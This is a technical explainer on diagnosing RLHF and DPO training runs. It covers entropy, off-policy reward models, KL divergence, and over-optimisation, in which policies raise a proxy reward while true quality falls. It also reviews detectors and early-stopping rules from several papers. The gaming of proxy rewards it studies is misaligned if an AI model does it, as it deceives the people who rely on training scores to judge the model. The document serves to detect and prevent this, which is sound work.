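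The size of an entropy collapse is easy to see in a log. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

Some evidence suggests that an early entropy collapse leads to worse models. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a stronger entropy term prevented the collapse and improved test performance. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy at a checkpoint rose with the total entropy over the run up to that point. Runs that differed in entropy only during the last few steps performed about equally well, so the whole entropy curve is more informative than its final value.

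However, entropy isn't a measure of quality. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and calculated rank correlations between entropy and test results. One column uses average accuracy over 64 attempts, and the other uses the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts:

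| Test | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On mathematics, higher entropy correlated with solving more problems at least once, as expected if it produces more varied attempts. It correlated only weakly with average accuracy on most of these tests. On programming, average accuracy was highest when entropy was low.

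These findings are compatible with the evidence about early entropy collapse. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. A rapid early fall in entropy is a reason to expect a plateau, but a model with higher entropy isn't necessarily better. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so we can be less sure how well it applies to RLHF with a learned reward model.

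Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch between 1 and 4. Adding updates made the later updates in each batch more off-policy. Entropy then changed faster and training rewards rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than 1%, and the share of problems solved at least once fell. The higher training reward therefore overstated the improvement.

### When the reward model becomes off-policy

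PPO samples new responses during training, but its reward model usually learned from older ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) formalises this mismatch. The reward model trains on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ but then scores responses from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the prompts may also come from a different distribution. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the reward model's training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the prompts and responses it scores during PPO.

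Tang and colleagues compared their proxy preference model with the gold model on pairs from successive stages of an online run. The proxy became less accurate as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data, but it was still generally more accurate than the policies were when used as classifiers. Each measurement used only 64 prompts, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single point.

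Collecting more preference data from the starting policy may not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited data of this kind, a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere learns the best fit for the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. In their two-dimensional toy task, the reward model was accurate at first but quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

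Their correction retrains the reward model on the original pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ is more likely to write than the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

This requires no new responses or labels. The team retrained after every 100,000 samples, reset the value model, and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold labels and judged the policy's summaries against reference summaries:

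| Training | Win rate, Pythia 1B | Win rate, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 31.6% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| PPO with one corrected reward model | 71.4% | 87.7% |
| PPO with two corrected reward models | 73.6% | 89.6% |

The gains are large, but reweighting accounts for only part of them. In a separate Pythia run, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised PPO's win rate to 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the full method's improvement.

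The reweighting in the language model experiments was also very mild. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. If the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair add up to 30, this reduces the weight from about 10 trillion to 1.03. The toy task used raw weights, so it is clearer evidence for the correction.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO. This sped up training and raised the true reward. Both methods make logged scores harder to compare, because scores from before and after a change of reward model aren't on the same scale.

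Fresh samples also can't make up for a poor judge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. With a weak reward model as judge, policies often won over 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. With a stronger reward model, win rates for one of the policies were 50% to 60%.

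A rising score on one kind of prompt is also weak evidence of progress on others. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO run on user prompts, the AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o as judge rose from 32.0 to 62.8, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### What each metric indicates in the three kinds of run

The table assumes that the online DPO run labels its pairs with a reward model. In the PPO column, margin and accuracy refer to the reward model, since the policy doesn't train on pairs.

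| Metric | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Fit to a fixed set of pairs, which can improve while the responses get worse | Little about quality; it can stay near 0.693 as the policy improves and resets when the reference model changes | Almost nothing about quality, because normalised advantages keep it near zero |
| Margin or accuracy | How well the policy separates existing responses | How well the policy ranks its own current responses; accuracy near 50% can be normal | On newly labelled pairs, whether the reward model is still accurate for the current policy |
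| Reward score | Available only if the trainer samples responses and scores them separately | The reward model's rating of current responses, on the prompts in the run | The same, with growing uncertainty as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data |
| Entropy | Spread of predictions on the dataset's text, not on what the policy writes | Variety in current responses; a rapid early fall warns of a plateau | The same, with faster changes if the trainer reuses each batch many times |

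## Over-optimisation and the use of KL divergence to track it

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the measure a run optimises while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF the measure is the reward model's score, and in DPO it is the loss on the preference pairs. Neither shows when responses start to get worse, because both can keep improving after that point. Researchers therefore plot quality against KL divergence from the reference model.

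### Following a gold and a proxy reward

Tracking true quality through an RLHF run is expensive because people would have to judge new responses at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used their gold reward model, which had labelled the proxies' training data, to score each policy as it trained against a proxy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

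They optimised with either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model makes mistakes too, so these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its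 labeller, which isn't quite the same as its departure from human judgement.

### The fitted curves

Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts form smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ the gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The team found both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. The best-of-n formula then passed a real test: they chose it with data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

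To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b - b\log d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

The gain at the peak is $b$ times this distance. The whole gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. For a worked example, take $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, which are invented values:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
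|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. The policy keeps at least 94% of the maximum gain anywhere between a KL of 25 and 100, so an engineer doesn't need to stop exactly at the peak, but training far past it loses much of the gain.

But small changes in the constants move the peak a long way. If $b$ were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak would be at a KL of 403, where the policy in the table has lost everything it gained. If $b$ were 0.25, it would be at 16. A KL that was safe with one reward model is therefore poor evidence about what is safe with another.

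For best-of-n, the gain reaches its maximum of $a^2/4b$ at a distance of $d = a/2b$. A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum score.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for high noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

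Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the policy producing text unlike the text the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

### Model size, data and the KL penalty

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, so the formula gives larger proxies a later and higher peak.

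More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score over a single pass, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it considerably.

The experiments covered only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL.

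In their experiments, runs with different KL penalties reached the same gold reward at the same KL, so the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. It did allow a higher proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They therefore left the penalty out of their other PPO runs, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Lambert instead gives the general rule that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL but may need more steps to reach that KL.

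How the KL limit should depend on the amount of data remained unclear, because Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Optimisation can be modelled as picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of $N$ normally distributed values grows as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, but $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ of them. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more KL can't reliably improve the result. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL by only 2.3 nats.

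The tests of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variance in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, it explained 99.2%, while a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The evidence that peak gold reward grows slowly with $M$ is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square-root form.

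These tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples, without training any policies, and the largest $n$ has a KL of only 8. The numerical limits don't carry over to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous update. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

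### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO results follow a similar curve, even though DPO has no proxy reward model to exploit. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with DPO, IPO or SLiC and plotted their win rates against KL. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of Reddit posts against the dataset's own. For all three losses, win rate rose with KL and then fell, so the runs that moved furthest from the reference model did worse than those that moved a moderate distance.

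Over-optimisation also happened within single runs. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, most runs with a small $\beta$, and so a wide KL budget, reached their best win rate after about a quarter of an epoch, or about 23,000 pairs and 180 updates. Win rate then declined while KL kept growing. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice when the decline began, so repeated passes over the data can't be the cause.

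Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. A difference of that size between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be noise, so the evidence is the pattern across many runs.

The severity of the decline varied with the method and the model size. At the same $\beta$, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. The smallest model reached high KL values and low win rates, and got worse almost from the start. A separate check with Gemma 2 2B on the HH-RLHF conversations gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC.

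With win rate in place of the gold reward, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't show which formula describes the curve.

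The early peak isn't a general rule either. In 2026, Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. Win rates against the starting models rose during the first few epochs, peaked much later than in the summarisation runs, and then dropped sharply.

### Length as a sign of a shallow reward

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much of the implicit reward is just length. They sampled responses from each trained policy on held-out prompts and fitted the regression

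$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the part that length leaves unexplained. The useful output is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. If it is near 1, the policy has mainly learned to favour responses of a certain length.

Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it also explained more in runs with a small KL budget. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest feature of the preference data first.

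A high share in the regression therefore doesn't indicate over-optimisation, since the share can be high in a run that has hardly moved from its starting model. Controlling length doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. When DPO was run with a length penalty at 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and the decline may even have been worse. At low KL, the model trained with the penalty also did worse than the one trained without it.

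### Why the symptoms differ between RLHF and DPO

In RLHF, if the reward model overrates responses unlike those in its training data, the policy learns to write more of them. The reward model's score then rises as quality falls. Comparing that score with a more trusted one for the same responses can show this.

Offline DPO has no separate score to compare, because its implicit reward is a function of the policy itself. The loss uses this reward only on responses in the dataset, so probability can move to a response outside the dataset while the loss falls, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C.

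The KL penalty in the original objective ought to limit such shifts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO enforces it only weakly. Near the start of training, where the log-ratio gap $\Delta$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

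The middle term pushes the policy toward the chosen responses, and the last term restrains it. If the pairs were sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the last term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term acts as a KL penalty. If they were sampled from the reference model, this is true only while the policy is close to that model. Once the two differ more, the last term restrains the policy only on responses that are likely under the reference model, and probability can shift to other responses.

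The team illustrated this with a choice among four responses. At high $\beta$, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. At low $\beta$, the two gradients differed and could even point in opposing directions. The squared term therefore fails to restrain the policy in the runs that move furthest from the reference model. Weighting each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the reference model to generate it made the gradients match again, and in their experiments it reduced over-optimisation.

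Another remedy, Barla and colleagues' PEPO, gives some support to the same explanation. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that are likely under all of them. With enough policies, its win rates rose and then levelled off where DPO's dropped. Sampling fresh pairs during training also helps, although Tang and colleagues found some decline at high KL in online runs too.

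### What KL divergence can show

KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but not in which direction. Suppose the reference model writes good and bad responses equally often. A policy that writes 90% good responses has a KL of 0.37, and so does one that writes 90% bad responses. Gao and colleagues also point out that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially with little increase in KL.

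KL also rises almost steadily through a PPO run, so its curve doesn't show where quality peaks. To find the peak, an engineer has to evaluate samples at several KL values with a judge not used in training. The result applies to that combination of model, reward model and method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives an example using an objective without a reference model. KL grew at a roughly constant rate in Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse. The 2.8-billion model was severely over-optimised at similar KL values, and even a clipping range of 0.0001 didn't stop its drift.

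New preference labels also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that retraining the reward model $k$ times, at equal distances, would raise the gain at a total distance $d$ by $b\,d\log k$, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up. In the example with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 7.4$ from 1.48 to 3.53, and the peak would be four times as far out. They did not test these assumptions, but if they hold, a KL limit from a run with one reward model is too strict for a run that replaces it regularly.

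KL is more useful within a single set-up. Gao and colleagues found clean trends for any one method, and a team that has located the peak once can use it to guide similar runs. Lambert notes that researchers also watch KL closely because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. In an offline DPO run, this check requires extra samples.

### Noise in KL estimates

Trainers can only estimate KL from samples of the policy's responses. The simplest method averages the log-ratio $\ell$ over these samples, where $\ell$ is the policy's log-probability of a response minus the reference model's. This estimate is correct on average, but $\ell$ is negative for any response that is more likely under the reference model than under the policy, so a small batch can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative.

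Many RLHF libraries offer a variant that adds $e^{-\ell} - 1$ to each log-ratio $\ell$. The extra term averages zero and keeps every value at or above zero, but it can be very large. The variant gives 1.1 for $\ell = 2$, 4.4 for $\ell = -2$, and about 22,000 for $\ell = -10$, so one unusual response can dominate a batch's average.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared these methods with one of their own. At every position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, and then adds up the results. It can't be negative, and it costs little extra because the models compute those distributions anyway. They used a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, on 512 prompts:

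| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Non-negative variant | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The ranges are standard deviations. With 64 prompts in a batch instead of 512, the plain estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, before counting differences in prompts between batches. A jump of half a unit between two logged steps would then be unremarkable.

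The choice of estimator also affected training. In five RLHF runs with each estimator, rewards and KL values varied widely between runs with the plain estimator but were consistent with the token-level one. In a larger set of runs, the token-level estimator produced 76% of the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

Training adds noise that no estimator can remove. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient and plotted each run's final reward score against its final KL. The score did not rise or fall consistently with KL, which the paper attributes to substantial statistical noise in training. If each setting is run only once, an apparent peak in the score may be due to chance.

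The KL values in this section are sums over a whole response. A KL of 55 over 200 tokens would appear as 0.275 in a log that reports the average per token.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Over-optimisation can in principle occur at a tiny KL as well as a large one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models whose errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. They proved that, with such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero while their true quality is no better than the reference model's.

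Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.006. With a light-tailed reward, a one-in-a-million response might score 14 instead, and the same shift would gain 0.014 points.

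The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of the problem in the two reward models they tested, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on text written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with very high scores found only sequences with modest scores, and these were extremely improbable. A policy that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

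Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the ordinary over-optimisation in these experiments. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are related to quality, with the features that earn undeserved reward also making responses worse.

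The result still means that a low KL cannot rule out over-optimisation. Capping the reward removes this danger in theory, but can hide real differences between responses when true rewards have heavy tails, as trading profits do. In a PPO run, the largest individual scores are worth logging alongside the mean, because a few responses with extreme scores can raise the mean while KL barely changes.

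### Which diagnostics to rely on as the risk grows

The reward score is most informative early in a run. In the worked example, the gold reward rises by 0.54 between $d = 1$ and $d = 3$ and falls by 0.52 between $d = 10$ and $d = 15$, but the proxy score would normally rise over both stretches. A rising proxy score can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in gold reward, and only the distance from the reference model gives some indication of which is more likely.

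Good values of DPO's loss, margin and accuracy are likewise less trustworthy late in a run than near the start. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall.

The larger the KL, the stronger the reason to look more closely. A low KL mainly means that the average response has not changed much. Once KL approaches values at which similar runs got worse, it is worth evaluating fresh responses with a trusted method. Even a modest test can catch a serious decline. For example, with 256 prompts at each of two checkpoints, a fall in win rate from 60% to 50% is a little over two standard errors.

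## Detecting over-optimisation without new human labels

An engineer running RLHF needs to know when a rising reward score no longer means better responses. Human ratings at every checkpoint are expensive, and response length, perplexity and KL divergence also change in healthy runs. Researchers have therefore tried to detect over-optimisation from the internal vectors of the reward model or policy, or from a separate evaluation of the responses.

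A detector can miss an over-optimised run, which then continues, or raise a false alarm on a healthy one. Recall is the share of over-optimised runs that the detector catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common over-optimisation is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of over-optimised runs and flags 10% of healthy ones. If 50 runs out of 100 are over-optimised, it raises 45 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 10 are over-optimised, it raises 9 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so its precision drops to 50%.

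### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with an information bottleneck, a narrow intermediate step that limits how much the model can retain about each response. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a short latent vector $s$, and a small network $g$ computes the score from that vector. Training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big) - \kappa\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y_c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y_r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

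The first term is the usual preference objective. In the second, $p(s \mid x,y)$ is the normal distribution from which the encoder draws $s$, and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is the standard normal, which is the same for every response. To store information about a response, the encoder must make $p(s \mid x,y)$ differ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, which incurs a penalty scaled by $\kappa$. The encoder therefore tends to keep the features that help predict preferences and drop the rest.

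The team then compared responses from before and after RLHF in this latent space. GPT-4 labelled a response as over-optimised if it was excessively cautious, strayed from the request or repeated itself. Most of these responses lay far from those of the supervised model. To track such outliers during a run, the team defined the Cluster Separation Index. A clustering algorithm first groups the policy's responses by their latent vectors. For each cluster $C_i$, the next step measures the distance $d_i$ from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from the supervised model. The index weights each distance by the number of responses in the cluster:

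$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If 10 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 68. The index also grows with the number of responses and depends on the encoder, so values are comparable only when both are the same.

In a 7-billion-parameter run against a standard reward model on HH-RLHF, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It remained much lower in a run against InfoRM. The jump coincided with the appearance of outliers in plots of the latent space, as expected, since the index measures outliers. This run had no gold reward, so the evidence that those outliers were bad responses comes from GPT-4's labels. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method reacts with some delay and requires generating and encoding responses to test prompts.

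### From distance to a statistical test

The follow-up, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced clusters with a test of each response. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the supervised model's latent vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean of the supervised responses, relative to how much those responses vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a response 0.5 from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it lies in the first direction and 5 if it lies in the second.

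If the supervised vectors follow a $k$-dimensional normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. Each response therefore gets a p-value, the probability that a supervised response would lie at least as far out. The method flags responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, and the share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). With 128 dimensions, the supervised responses have a mean $D^2$ of 128, and a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a $D^2$ of about 168.

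A healthy run should therefore start with an MOP near 1%, because the test is designed to flag 1% of ordinary supervised responses. The real baseline may differ, since the method first removes extreme supervised responses to make the distribution closer to normal. The 1% is a false-alarm rate for single responses, so an engineer still has to choose the MOP at which to stop a run.

The experiments covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 again labelled the over-optimised responses, and these had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the other responses after RLHF. In runs against a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate over-optimised responses from the others. This casts some doubt on the earlier index, which uses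 Euclidean distance, although that index measures clusters rather than single responses.

Miao and colleagues also used the MOP to decide when to stop Llama 2 7B runs. On two datasets, stopping early gave a higher GPT-4 win rate than either completing the run or training with a KL penalty. This is the best evidence that the MOP is useful, because win rate measures the resulting model rather than the position of its responses. But late training was harmful in these runs, so a fixed early stopping point might also have helped.

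Both detectors depend on InfoRM's bottleneck. In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to over-optimised responses. A team that already has a standard reward model would need to train a separate InfoRM to use the detectors. If the InfoRM is trained on the same preference pairs, it may share some of the reward model's errors. And if its encoder has discarded a feature, such as whether a citation is real, responses that differ only in that feature will have similar latent vectors.

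A small p-value means that a response is unusual for the supervised model, not necessarily worse, so a policy that learns a valuable new kind of answer could trigger a false alarm. The test could also miss faults outside GPT-4's three criteria, such as invented facts in a fluent answer that isn't repetitive, cautious or off-topic. The published evidence consists mainly of plots of the two groups, so it doesn't establish how often either error would occur in practice.

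### The policy's hidden embeddings

The policy's own hidden embeddings may also distinguish over-optimised responses, without a special reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested this as part of the case for their method, R2M. They took 100 UltraFeedback prompts and sorted responses from RL training by hand, with eight over-optimised and eight normal responses for each prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct processed each prompt and response, and the team averaged the last layer's hidden embeddings over the tokens. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of averages:

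| Pair of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both over-optimised | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

The gap suggests that a classifier could separate the two groups, but the team did not build one. Averages don't show how much the groups overlap, so they don't give a threshold, a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. A practical detector would need examples of normal responses for comparison and probably over-optimised ones, which someone would have to label. It would also have to process all the text with the same version of the model, because the hidden embeddings of an unchanged response shifted considerably between training steps.

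R2M tries to prevent over-optimisation by feeding the policy's hidden embeddings into the reward model's scoring layers and retraining those layers at every step. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and RLOO, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the embeddings with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the embeddings do contain information that the reward model can use. The R2M policy also spent more of its training at a high KL and a high reward than the ordinary RLOO policy, so an alarm based on KL alone could have flagged the better run as over-optimised.

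### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

A much simpler approach is to evaluate the policy regularly and stop training once its score declines. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for computing clusters that train many models at once. The score can be a benchmark result or a win rate on held-out prompts. EvalStop ends an RLHF run after two consecutive declines, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

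All the runs in the study were simulated. The software generated 200 fine-tuning jobs per trial from formulas, and about 80% of the jobs were RLHF. In roughly 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others, it improved until the end, apart from random noise. The team compared EvalStop with two other rules over five random seeds:

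| Stopping rule | Over-optimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every RLHF run at 65% of training | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |

The loss rule has the same precision as stopping every RLHF run, so its alarms did not help identify which RLHF runs were over-optimised. This is because the simulation was designed so that the loss levels off at the same stage in both groups. The 38.3% and 24.7% figures therefore result from that assumption and were not measured in real training.

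The third column also needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stops, but a rule that stops every RLHF run would then score 100%. The figures instead fit a calculation that also counts the other fine-tuning jobs as healthy. EvalStop's false-alarm rate could be up to 2.3% among healthy RLHF runs alone, which is still very low.

Requiring more declines before stopping a run reduces false alarms but misses more over-optimised runs. Each simulated trial contained about 92 over-optimised runs. A rule that required one decline stopped 127 runs, at least 35 of them healthy. A rule that required three stopped 57, so it missed at least 35 over-optimised runs, and a rule that required four stopped only 2.

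Noise in the evaluation weakens the detector considerably:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Over-optimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 2.9% | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 11.6% | 85.3% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% | 81.1% |

A win rate near 50% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05, so evaluations this small already fall in the middle of the table.

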